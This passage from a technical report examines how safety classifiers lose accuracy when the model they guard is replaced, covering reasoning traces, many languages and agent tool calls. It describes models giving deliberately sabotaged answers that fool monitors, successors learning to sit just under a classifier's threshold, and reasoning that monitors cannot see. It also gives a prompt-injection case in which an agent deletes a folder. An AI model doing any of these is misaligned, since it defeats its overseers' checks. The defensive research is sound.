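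On stories, the false-positive rate fell from 22% to 14% for HarmBench, from 10% to 4% for ShieldGemma and from 12% to 6% for WildGuard. These three classifiers flagged less of everything, harmful or not, so a lower threshold would probably recover some of the lost detections, though perhaps not all. HarmBench's true-positive rate fell by 24 points and its false-positive rate by only 8, which suggests that it also got worse at telling harmful content from harmless content. Eiras and colleagues did not report scores, so it is unknown how much of the loss came from lower scores overall and how much from worse separation. An operator who has the scores can find out by comparing AUROC on the two styles.

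Turning an answer into a story is a bigger change than most model updates would make. Adding bullet points is more realistic, and it changed the number of answers each classifier missed by at most one. So a change of format alone is a weak reason to retrain the classifier but a good reason to revalidate it.

The experiment also suggests a way to get test data with little new labelling. If labels stay correct this reliably after rewriting, an operator can have a language model rewrite old labelled answers in the successor's style and keep the labels, after checking a sample by hand. The same rewritten answers can serve as training data if no threshold works. They only cover style, and won't contain any new kind of harm that the successor can produce.

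### From refusals to partial help

Older models mostly either refused a dangerous request or complied with it. OpenAI moved away from this with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method with three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives only general guidance, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that similarly trains models to offer explanations and safer options.

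One of OpenAI's examples is a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a firework compound remotely. The older model, o3, gave full details when the request sounded like an engineering problem and refused when it was blunter. GPT-5 apologised, declined to give any numbers, referred the user to safety standards for professional displays, and offered to draft a checklist for equipment suppliers.

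The training reward is r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. Full instructions for a weapon get s = 0, so their reward is 0. General guidance with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6, more than either. But a slightly unsafe answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 gets 0.72, which is higher still. The method could therefore leave some answers close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

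According to Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and by 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On biology prompts, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

That is good for users but makes answers harder for the old classifier to judge. Harmless answers to dangerous requests used to be short refusals. Now they discuss the dangerous topic at length, so the classifier may flag them by mistake. Harmful answers contain less explicit detail, so it may miss more of them. Both effects are predictions, because Yuan and colleagues did not run an older classifier on the new answers, but an operator can check them with the replay test from the previous section.

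The labels can be a problem too. If people labelled the classifier's training data by asking whether the model refused or complied, many of the new answers fit neither label:

| Answer to a dangerous request | Refused or complied? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Refused | No |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | Mostly refused | No |
| General guidance without usable detail | Partly complied | No |
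| General guidance with one dangerous detail | Partly complied | Yes |
| Full instructions | Complied | Yes |

The third and fourth rows get the same refusal label but opposite harm labels. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because a classifier that learned to detect compliance has no basis for scoring the fourth row above the third. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers counted any partial compliance as harmful, so a classifier trained on their labels would probably flag much of what GPT-5 is designed to do.

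Some newer classifiers, including PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, label refusal and harm separately. Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version detects refusals with an F1 score of 94.6 on one benchmark and 90.2 on another. Both benchmarks are older than GPT-5, so those scores are weak evidence of how well it classifies answers that mix refusal with help.

Prompt labels are as unsuitable for training a response classifier as for testing one. In the 41,944 prompt-answer pairs of *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, the prompt's label matched the answer's label only 50.46% of the time, barely better than chance. Part of the mismatch arose because prompts labeled "malicious" did not always ask for something harmful. Only 520 of the 3,178 came from a collection of harmful instructions. The others were mostly prompt injections, which try to override a model's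 instructions and may ask for nothing harmful. Still, the conclusion that at least 93% of answers to malicious prompts were safe matters to anyone who trained a response classifier on prompt labels.

The same study measured the effect of retraining on answer labels using AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold. Random guessing would score about 0.036 here, the share of harmful pairs. Given the prompt and the answer, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.252 before fine-tuning and 0.885 afterwards. WildGuard, whose original training data already had separate labels for harmful answers, improved only from 0.615 to 0.685. The training set had about 1,100 harmful pairs among 29,710, so a classifier can learn a new set of labels from fairly few harmful examples. However, the same language model labelled the training and test answers, and both sets came from the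 same seven models, so the study doesn't show how well the retrained classifiers would handle answers from any other model.

### Answers that only sound harmful

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (September 2025), Panfilov and colleagues found that some frontier models respond to dangerous requests with answers that sound harmful but contain subtle errors that make them useless. More capable models did this more convincingly. The behaviour also varied unpredictably between models of the same family, so an operator cannot assume that a successor will behave like its predecessor.

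Every output-based monitor in the study misclassified these answers. Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a cruder example, in which a chatbot explains how to send hate mail using invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four automated judges, including WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier, labelled the answer harmful, but a human did not.

When a classifier flags such answers, they are false positives. The system described earlier produces 1,000 harmful answers in 100,000, and its classifier has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose the successor model replaces 300 of the harmful answers with useless ones, and the classifier flags 90% of those as well. It still raises 1,890 flags, but only 630 are correct. Precision falls from 48% to 33%, and this drop cannot be detected from the number of flags.

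Whether these errors matter depends on how the flags are used. Blocking a fake bomb recipe doesn't harm honest users, and the operator may want to know who asked for it. The errors do more damage in testing, where they make a successor model look more dangerous than it is. If the operator raises the threshold to bring the false-positive rate back down, the classifier may also let real instructions through.

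Retraining is unlikely to help much. A sabotaged recipe may differ from a working one by a single wrong temperature, so both the text classifier and the people labelling its training data would need expert knowledge to tell them apart. Panfilov and colleagues had more success with simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, which reliably detected the deception. An operator without access to the activations can count an apparently serious attempt at harmful instructions as harmful, and label the test data accordingly.

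### When the developer trained the successor against the old classifier

Developers sometimes use a safety classifier's verdicts to train the next model it will guard. That model then learns what the classifier lets through, so the classifier's past accuracy becomes a poor predictor of its accuracy on the new model.

*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) explains that training which penalises only blocked answers gives as much credit for a classifier score just under the threshold as for one near zero. If more detail makes an answer more helpful but also raises its score, the model does best by adding detail until the score almost reaches the threshold. Answers then collect where the classifier is least certain, so it more often blocks safe answers and allows harmful ones.

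Their argument runs as follows. Let t be an answer's score, τ the threshold, U₀(t) the value of passing the answer and U₁(t) the value of blocking it. A higher score means a greater chance of harm, so U₀ falls or stays level as t rises, while U₁ rises or stays level. At the best threshold the two are equal. The system's value is

U(t) = max{U₀(t), U₁(t)},

and this is lowest at t = τ. To take a simple case, suppose the score equals the probability of harm, a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. Then U₀ = 1 − 2t, U₁ = 2t − 1 and U = |2t − 1|. At a score of 0.5 the value is 0, since either decision is a coin toss. At 0.1 or 0.9 it is 0.8.

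The remedy, which Ball and Haupt call Boundary Guidance, rewards the model for keeping away from the threshold on either side:

R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|,

where x is the request, y the answer and u a separate score for helpfulness. Oddly, a harmful answer earns more if it is blatant, because the classifier can then easily block it.

Ball and Haupt trained four models this way on 7,880 prompts, with Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. GPT-4.1 then graded the complete system, including the classifier's blocks:

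| Model | Helpfulness before | After | Harmfulness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell in every model, and the small loss of helpfulness in the largest was not statistically significant. Without the helpfulness term, the three larger models did about as well, but the smallest began refusing nearly everything and its helpfulness dropped to 1.40. A variant that explicitly rewarded more harmful answers to harmful prompts backfired, raising harmfulness in three of the four models because the classifier missed some of the more explicit answers. Weak classifiers were also a problem. With the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, the 7B model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

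These results are better evidence for the remedy than for the diagnosis. Ball and Haupt compared their models with the originals but not with models trained only to avoid being blocked, and they did not measure whether such models' scores cluster below the threshold. Each result also comes from a single training run, with answers of at most 96 tokens.

The Qwen Team's report contains some indirect evidence. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the reward. When the team rewarded only safety, the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When it also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the rate instead fell to 5.3%. WildGuard, which was not used in the training, classified 98.1% of the resulting model's answers as safe, but a much larger Qwen model classified only 86.5% as safe. If the larger model is right, 13.5% of the answers were harmful, and WildGuard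 caught at most 14% of those, since it flagged only 1.9% of all answers. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 67% before the training. The larger model may just be stricter, but the pattern is what one would expect if training removes the harmful answers that classifiers recognise and leaves the ones they miss.

An operator can look for this problem by plotting the classifier's scores for the successor's answers. A cluster just below the threshold is a warning sign if the old model's answers did not form one. Lowering the threshold would catch the harmless answers in the cluster as well as the harmful ones, so the operator will probably have to retrain the classifier or add a second one. The second should be one that the developer did not use in training. Ball and Haupt leave open how their method performs when the system runs a different classifier from the one used in training.

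### Languages the classifier never learned

A successor model may be fluent in languages that its predecessor handled badly, and users will then start writing to it in those languages. The classifier may still handle them badly. For example, *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety classifiers for Polish, points out that Llama Guard supports eight languages, which don't include Polish.

The Qwen Team tested several classifiers on prompts and answers in many languages. These are some of the F1 scores, with Qwen3Guard in its stricter mode:

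| Classifier | Prompts: English | Prompts: Arabic | Prompts: 30 other languages | Answers: English | Answers: Arabic | Answers: 8 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 62.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 66.4 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| WildGuard | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 | 74.5 | 44.4 | 58.8 |
| NemoGuard | 95.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 | 76.9 | 63.6 | 69.6 |
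| PolyGuard | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 78.4 | 77.2 | 77.0 |

WildGuard and NemoGuard are among the best classifiers in English but among the worst in Arabic, so English scores barely predict scores in other languages. The scores of PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which were trained on many languages, drop much less. But PolyGuard has an advantage on the answer benchmark, because its developers built that benchmark by the same method as its training data.

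Kumar and colleagues found similar gaps on other data. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, the classifier MD-Judge scored 91.2 in English and 38.5 in other languages, while PolyGuard fell only from 93.9 to 86.4. But on another set, XSafety, PolyGuard fell from 72.1 to 35.3. Classifiers can also do poorly in languages they officially support. Llama Guard 3 caught only 11.5% of toxic Thai tweets, although Thai is one of its eight supported languages. It also caught only 40% of toxic texts in an English dataset, so some of the Thai failure must come from a different definition of harm.

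Safety classifiers also perform worse when a text mixes languages. MD-Judge's score fell from 91.2 to 50.0 when researchers mixed several languages into English prompts, and PolyGuard's fell from 94.1 to 88.6.

There is less evidence for languages with little training data. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two classifiers with human labels on answers to 50 harmful prompts per language. The better classifier agreed with the human labels on 100% of the Korean answers, 86% of the Bengali and Telugu ones, and 70% of the Swahili ones. With only 50 answers, the true figure for Swahili could be from about 56% to 81%. The annotators read Korean translations, so translation errors could also have affected the labels.

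The guarded model's own safety training may be weak in the same languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) sent 313 harmful prompts to Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, in each of several languages. Qwen3Guard flagged 6 of its answers in English and 179 in Bengali. If those counts are right and a classifier misses 10% of harmful answers in both languages, about 18 harmful answers would reach users in Bengali and fewer than one in English. A false-negative rate that is acceptable in English may therefore be too high in other languages.

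Operators should measure error rates for each language separately. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) did this for a multilingual classifier at every major stage of training and used the gap between English and multilingual results as the main warning sign.

### Translating before retraining

Before retraining a classifier for a new language, an operator can try two simpler fixes, the first of which is to set a separate threshold for that language. Qwen3Guard labels some items "controversial", which its strict mode counts as harmful and its loose mode does not. Switching from strict to loose lowered the F1 score from 92.1 to 74.8 on English prompts, and from 83.9 to 43.9 on prompts in the thirty other languages. Evidently, the classifier often labelled harmful prompts in those languages "controversial" rather than harmful, so a threshold chosen on English data could miss many of them.

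The second fix is to translate each answer into English and run the old classifier on the translation. This requires no new training data, and some evidence suggests it would work. Kumar and colleagues had people label English texts and their translations into 16 languages as harmful or safe. The majority labels for the two versions agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Individual labellers agreed with each other much less, at 0.46, so the result depends on taking a majority vote. The study also used translations from English, while an operator would need to translate into English.

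Direct comparisons between translating and retraining are hard to find, so the operator will have to run one. Native speakers label a sample of the successor's answers, and the old classifier judges each answer twice, once in the original language and once translated into English. If its error rates on the English versions are acceptable, the classifier does not need retraining. However, translation adds delay and cost, and it is hard to use with classifiers that score an answer word by word as the model writes it. A translating model might also tone down harmful text or refuse to translate it.

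If translation fails, the operator can translate the classifier's old English training data and retrain on that. Kumar and colleagues trained one version of PolyGuard only on translated data and another with 430,000 real multilingual conversations added. The first version scored 74.6 on a group of multilingual benchmarks from other sources, and the second scored 74.9. Removing the worst translations did not consistently help, so the translations apparently don't have to be perfect.

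Neither approach will cover harms that are specific to a place. An ethnic slur or a reference to a local conflict may look harmless in English, and English training data is unlikely to contain it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) argues for this reason that safety tests must go beyond translated benchmarks. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) is one attempt to do that for African languages, with policies that reflect local culture. For a language that matters to the operator, at least some harmful test examples should come from people who live where it is spoken.

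## Long reasoning traces

Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its working in a reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of words. An operator who switches to such a model has to decide whether the old response classifier should read the trace as well as the answer, and if so, how.

*ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports traces of more than 3,000 tokens, while answers in ordinary safety datasets had at most about 500. Traces also contained more second thoughts, marked by words such as "wait" and "however". A classifier's context window limits how many tokens it can read at once, and many small classifiers can read only 512. If the software cuts off whatever doesn't fit, nothing checks the rest of the trace. A larger context window solves that problem, but one harmful paragraph among thirty harmless ones may still barely change the score.

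### When a trace and its answer need different labels

Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's parcel locker unnoticed. The model's reasoning trace contains the type of lock, the tool that would open it and how to use that tool, followed by the conclusion that this would be theft. The answer is a one-line refusal. Anyone who reads the trace learns the method, so the trace is unsafe even though the answer is safe.

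A safe trace can also precede an unsafe answer. Another user asks how parcel lockers work, and the trace contains only a remark that the question sounds like it came from a locksmith student and deserves a full reply. The answer then explains how to open a locker without a key.

In a third case, the model writes in its trace that the user seems to want to steal parcels and that it should refuse. The trace is safe because it mentions a crime without helping anyone commit it, but a classifier that learned to associate talk of theft with harm may flag it anyway. Li and colleagues use a middle label, "potentially harmful", for traces that hint at a harmful method without the details needed to carry it out. Their classifier was right on 81.7% of these, compared with 98.9% of plainly harmful traces and 89.6% of safe ones.

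*TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) gives a real example of an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. A user asked how to hide mace from airport security. In its trace, the model described ways to conceal it, then refused in its answer.

How much a long reasoning trace matters to the classifier depends on who can read the trace. If the operator hides it, the old classifier can keep checking only the answer, and the replay test will show whether it still works. If users see a summary of the trace, the classifier should check the summary too. If users see the trace itself, something has to check the trace, because they will already have read it by the time a refusal appears at the end.

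### Giving the old classifier the whole trace

The simplest check is to give the old response classifier the trace in place of the answer. Li and colleagues tried this in a pilot study with 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial reasoning models. Three experts labelled every item, about half of them as unsafe. Wu and colleagues ran a larger test with 18 classifiers and 5,000 sets of request, trace and answer. They used Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and a modified version of each that rarely refuses. Three large language models labelled the data by majority vote.

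These are F1 scores for five classifiers that appear in both studies, first on answers and then on traces. The last column comes from Wu and colleagues.

| Classifier | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 | Qwen3 and Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 36 → 13 | 37 → 16 | 42 → 7 | 35 → 24 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 42 → 11 | 39 → 37 | 49 → 37 | 63 → 64 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 30 → 13 | 30 → 30 | 57 → 44 | 66 → 63 |
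| Llama Guard 4 | 45 → 23 | 35 → 19 | 45 → 29 | 63 → 51 |
| WildGuard | 54 → 21 | 65 → 53 | 67 → 53 | 70 → 60 |

Traces were usually harder to classify than answers, but the gap depended on the classifier and on the model that wrote the traces. Across the 18 classifiers in the larger study, average F1 fell only from 70.5 on answers to 66.3 on traces, and four classifiers did slightly better on traces. Harm was about equally common in both (45% of answers and 46% of traces), so a difference in prevalence can't explain the drop.

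The pilot's scores are poor even on answers. If half the items are unsafe, a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 67, and only one score in the first three columns reaches that. If at least half of Llama Guard 4's flags on Claude's traces were correct, its score of 23 means it caught only about 13% to 15% of the unsafe traces.

Claude's traces averaged only 228 tokens, and length was not the main problem. The classifiers caught between 4% and 36% of the unsafe traces even among those of 128 tokens or fewer. When Li and colleagues read some of these traces, they found that Claude had presented harmful material as medical or workplace-safety education, which a longer context window would not help a classifier catch.

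### New instructions or new training

Li and colleagues then trained classifiers specifically for traces. They collected 7,000 requests with traces from four open reasoning models and had three language models label each trace after analysing it step by step. Removing the analysis step from one large labelling model's instructions cut its accuracy from 89.4% to 67.5%. The researchers trained small Llama models first on about 4,000 traces where all three labellers agreed, and then on about 3,000 harder ones, each paired with a correct and an incorrect analysis.

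People labelled the test set of 2,200 traces. Some came from the same four open models, and others from four commercial models that were absent from the training data. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Classifier | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.2 | 33.7 |
| WildGuard | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| MD-Judge | 80.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3's instructions | 76.0 | 65.6 |
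| GPT-4o, instructions for traces | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Llama Guard 3's instructions | 80.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instructions for traces | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| ReasoningShield 3B | 91.8 | 81.4 |

Training on traces worked, since a model with 3 billion parameters beat much larger classifiers. But GPT-4o gained 12 to 15 points from new instructions alone, and Qwen2.5 with the same instructions slightly outscored ReasoningShield on the commercial models. An operator whose classifier reads written instructions each time it runs should therefore try rewriting them before retraining. The operator also has to test the result, because the same instructions lowered Gemma 3's score on the commercial models from 74.4 to 51.3.

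ReasoningShield had an advantage in this test because the human labels followed its own definitions and counted "potentially harmful" traces as unsafe. Some of the ordinary classifiers' apparent misses may be disagreements about what counts as harm. ReasoningShield's score also fell by 10 points on traces from the commercial models, which were outside its training data. Those traces may be harder to judge, since every classifier in the table did worse on them, but the drop is a reason to revalidate even a specialised trace classifier when the model changes again.

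Other results also make it hard to predict how much training on traces will help. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard's training data included traces from several reasoning models, among them the Qwen3 series. On the team's own set of human-labelled traces, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 84.0 and PolyGuard scored 81.1. But in the test by Wu and colleagues, which used Qwen3 traces, a version of PolyGuard scored higher, with 82.6 to Qwen3Guard's 75.7.

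A classifier that flags a long trace is more useful if it can also point to the harmful passage, because a human reviewer otherwise has to read all of it. Wu and colleagues compared the evidence in classifiers' explanations with the passages their labellers picked out, and the best score for word overlap on traces was only 14.9 out of 100. ReasoningShield did well on a looser measure. Reviewers judged that its analysis identified the right evidence in 89.2% of 120 risky traces.

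### Splitting the trace into windows

An operator can also cut the trace into short windows, run the old classifier on each, and flag the trace if any window reaches the threshold. Li and colleagues tried this on 200 traces with 100-token windows. Without retraining, Llama Guard 4's F1 score rose from 50.7 to 76.7 and WildGuard's from 63.9 to 85.3. ReasoningShield scored 92.5 when it read each trace whole, so using windows closed about three quarters of the gap between WildGuard and ReasoningShield.

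F1 alone doesn't show the cost in false alarms. Each window gives the classifier another chance to flag a harmless trace by mistake. If the false-positive rate per window is α and the m windows are independent, the chance that a harmless trace is flagged is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

A reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens contains 100 windows of 100 tokens each. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one window in a harmless trace of this length is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%.

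| Windows in the trace | Harmless traces flagged at 0.1% per window | Rate per window that keeps the total at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.001% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 0.0002% |

A successor that writes longer traces therefore sets off more false alarms, even if each window is as easy to judge as before.

Windows in a real trace are not independent, because a trace usually stays on one subject. If all 100 windows always got the same verdict, the trace would have the same false-positive rate as a single window, 0.1%. Most cases lie in between. Suppose 1% of harmless traces are about a sensitive subject such as poisons, and each window in them has a 5% chance of a false alarm. For the average over all windows to stay at 0.1%, the rate in the other traces must be about 0.05%. The classifier then flags 5.9% of all harmless traces, compared with 9.5%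 if windows were independent. But it flags 99.4% of the harmless traces about sensitive subjects, so a toxicologist would find the system almost unusable.

To bring the total false-positive rate back to 0.1% with 100 independent windows, the operator has to raise the threshold until each window's rate is 0.001%. The classifier can then miss many more harmful windows. Suppose the scores of harmless windows follow a normal distribution, and those of harmful windows follow the same distribution shifted up by 4 standard deviations. The threshold has to move from 3.09 to 4.26 standard deviations above the harmless average, and the share of harmful windows caught falls from 82% to 40%. If a trace has five harmful windows with independent scores, the classifier still has a 92% chance of catching at least one. If only one window is harmful, the classifier will probably miss it.

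To choose a threshold without estimating the correlation, the operator can run the classifier on many harmless traces from the successor, record the highest window score in each, and set the threshold so that only 0.1% of these scores reach it. With 10,000 traces, that means ten false alarms. This method needs no harmful examples, but the operator has to repeat it if traces get longer. The operator should also check the false-positive rate separately for sensitive subjects.

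Splitting a trace into windows also removes context. An instruction to heat a mixture for another hour may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the model wrote much earlier. Another paper called *TRACE* (2026), about long records of agents' actions, points out that evidence of risk can be sparse, delayed or spread over several places. Overlapping windows help when a boundary cuts a harmful sentence in two, but they don't connect passages that are pages apart. Including the user's request in every window provides some context, but the classifier then has to process the request a hundred times.

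A classifier trained on whole traces can avoid these problems if its context window is long enough. Li and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning until their traces reached about 10,000 tokens. ReasoningShield still had an F1 score of 89.7 on these traces, while Llama Guard 4, which also read them whole, scored 28.1.

### Judging the trace as the model writes it

A streaming classifier gives a new verdict after every token, as Anthropic's answer classifier does. The Qwen Team built a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. The team calls its loss of accuracy compared with the whole-text version "modest". ReasoningShield is unsuitable for streaming because it writes out an analysis before its verdict. A version built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 13 seconds per trace.

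In its comparison of streaming classifiers, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a text as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point. The rule is the same as for windows, but a streaming classifier gives a verdict at every token. Consecutive verdicts are based on almost the same text, so 10,000 tokens give far fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a false alarm. The operator can again set the threshold from the highest score in each harmless trace.

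Early verdicts are probably less reliable on traces than on answers. Most of the information classifiers got from an answer came from its first 10%, as described in an earlier section. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) found that classifiers run on models' internal activations gradually got better at detecting harm as they read more of the trace. The level at which their scores settled was the most informative feature.

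That finding fits badly with a rule that reacts to any single alarm. A model may consider a harmful method and then reject it, so the score rises and then falls. If users watch the trace live, the system has to act on the peak score, because by the end they have already read the method. If the trace is hidden and the operator only wants to know whether the model decided to help, the final score is a better guide. An operator who wants to show traces but doesn't trust early verdicts can hold each trace back until the classifier has read all of it, though users then have to wait.

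### Retraining on the wrong traces

A classifier trained on traces can still fail if the successor's traces look different. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a relevant competition at PAN, a workshop series on text analysis. The task is to decide, given a request, a trace and an answer, whether the trace is safe and whether the answer is safe. The requests included openly harmful ones, jailbreaks, and harmless ones with alarming words. The organisers planned to take the training data from existing datasets and add traces from the latest models to the test set, so the data would change much as an operator's does when a new model arrives.

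One entrant, Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, trained a classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, was 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the test set. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when both classes are equally common. The test traces were much shorter than those used for training, so this was the opposite of the usual problem with length:

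| | Training traces | Test traces |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 40 to 56 | about 5 |
| Characters | 8,000 to 12,000 | 424 on average |
| Languages | 1 | more than 15 |

XLM-RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so it could usually read a whole test trace at once but not a whole training trace. Because length and language changed together, the result doesn't show which did more damage. Simpler classifiers also failed. One based on word frequencies fell from 0.793 to 0.500, and one based on 28 measured text features fell from 0.502 to 0.362.

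Condrey blames validation data that resembled the training data, because a classifier can score well on it by relying on features that are missing from the test set. This is convincing, but the paper overstates it by claiming that the best model in validation did worst in the test, when its own figures show that model came second of four. An operator who retrains a classifier should validate it on traces from the successor model, not only on a random part of the training data.

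Condrey got better results by largely ignoring the reasoning. Claude Sonnet judged whether the request was harmful, and a program searched the trace for refusal phrases in 22 languages. The system labelled a trace unsafe only if Sonnet judged the request harmful and the program found no refusal. This scored 0.640. Adding verdicts from other prompts and models raised the score to 0.66, which put Condrey third of seven teams. The winning team scored 0.75.

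The rule still works when the length of the trace changes, but it can't detect harmful detail in a trace that also contains a refusal. It would label the first parcel-locker trace safe if the model had also written its refusal there. Competition entrants also had to score each step, and Condrey came second on that measure by copying the trace's label onto every step. This doesn't help a reviewer find the harmful step.

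### When the reasoning is no longer visible

A successor may also write down less of its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One test used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

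Retraining can't restore information that is no longer in the text. Suppose a model gives the same vague answer to the same request twice, once after working out how to help with something harmful and once after misunderstanding the question. A classifier can learn to tell the two apart only if the model writes out its reasoning. Otherwise, the classifier receives identical text both times and has no basis for giving different scores.

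This matters less for a filter that only checks the text for harmful instructions, since users can't follow instructions the model never wrote. It matters more if the operator uses the trace to interpret ambiguous answers. The operator can measure how much a classifier depends on the trace by comparing its error rates on a labelled test set with and without the traces.

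## Tool calls and agent actions

An operator may switch from a model that only answers questions to an agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a file system, browser or payment service. Much of an agent's output consists of tool calls. Each call names a tool and gives its arguments, for example `send_money(account="4471", amount=200)`. A program executes the call and returns the result, then the agent chooses its next step.

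A tool call can do harm as soon as the program executes it, whereas a written answer usually does harm through a person who reads it. The call's wording may also look ordinary. In a case from the *TRACE* paper on agents' records, a user complained that an assembly line was too slow, and the agent raised its speed setting from 5 to 8. The record counts as unsafe because a faster line can be a physical hazard, but the paper's classifier missed it. The classifier tended to underrate such risks when a record had no signs of an attack, such as a planted instruction or a permission violation.

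### The same command in two trajectories

The same command can be right in one trajectory and harmful in another. Suppose an agent issues the command `rm -r /shared/reports/2023`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. In the first trajectory, the user has written that the 2023 reports are now in the archive and the old folder can be deleted. The agent checks that the archive is complete before issuing the command. In the second, the user has asked only for a summary of the reports, but one report contains a planted instruction for AI assistants to delete the folder (a prompt injection), and the agent obeys.

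A classifier that reads only a folder-deletion command must give harmful and legitimate uses of it the same score. Retraining can't supply the missing information, just as it can't supply reasoning that a model doesn't write down. If the agent issues the command 1,000 times and 50 of those are harmful, any threshold either blocks 950 legitimate deletions or lets all 50 harmful ones through. The classifier can at best learn that the command has a 5% probability of being harmful. That probability rises if a successor agent deletes folders uninvited more often, even though the commands and the definition of harm stay the same.

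The order of steps can matter as much as the user's instructions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks each call against formal rules. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, it stopped 411 calls for their timing, mostly because the agent had not yet authenticated the customer or read the relevant record. Rules like these need no training data, but they only work for tools with predictable effects. On a second benchmark, the system stopped 13% of the blocked calls as a precaution because they used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands.

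### What the classifier has to read

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write the classifier's task as

y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T),

where a_t is the call the agent proposes at step t, H_t is the record of earlier actions and results, u is the user's request and T is the description of the available tools. A classifier can tell the two deletions apart if it receives u and H_t as well as the command.

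Showing a classifier more of an agent's transcript can make it perform worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with written instructions, that guards the company's coding agent. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A version that read only the calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The company thinks a shorter record is easier to judge and makes the agent's explanations less likely to sway the verdict. Leaving out the results also keeps the classifier from reading instructions planted in them.

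This choice limits the classifier in the deletion example. It can detect that a request for a summary doesn't authorise deleting a folder, but in the legitimate case it can't check whether the archive was complete, because that information came from a tool.

When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the second agent's record, so a task the user never wanted looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, because that agent's record still contains the user's own words.

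### Where a tool call goes in a chat template

Most chat classifiers have one input slot for the user's message and another for the model's answer. An operator who keeps such a classifier has to put tool calls and results into one of these slots, and the choice of slot can greatly change the scores.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, gave four classifiers descriptions of business conduct that either broke a regulation or complied with it. They ran each classifier twice, with the description in the request slot and in the response slot. These are the AUROCs, with the request slot first:

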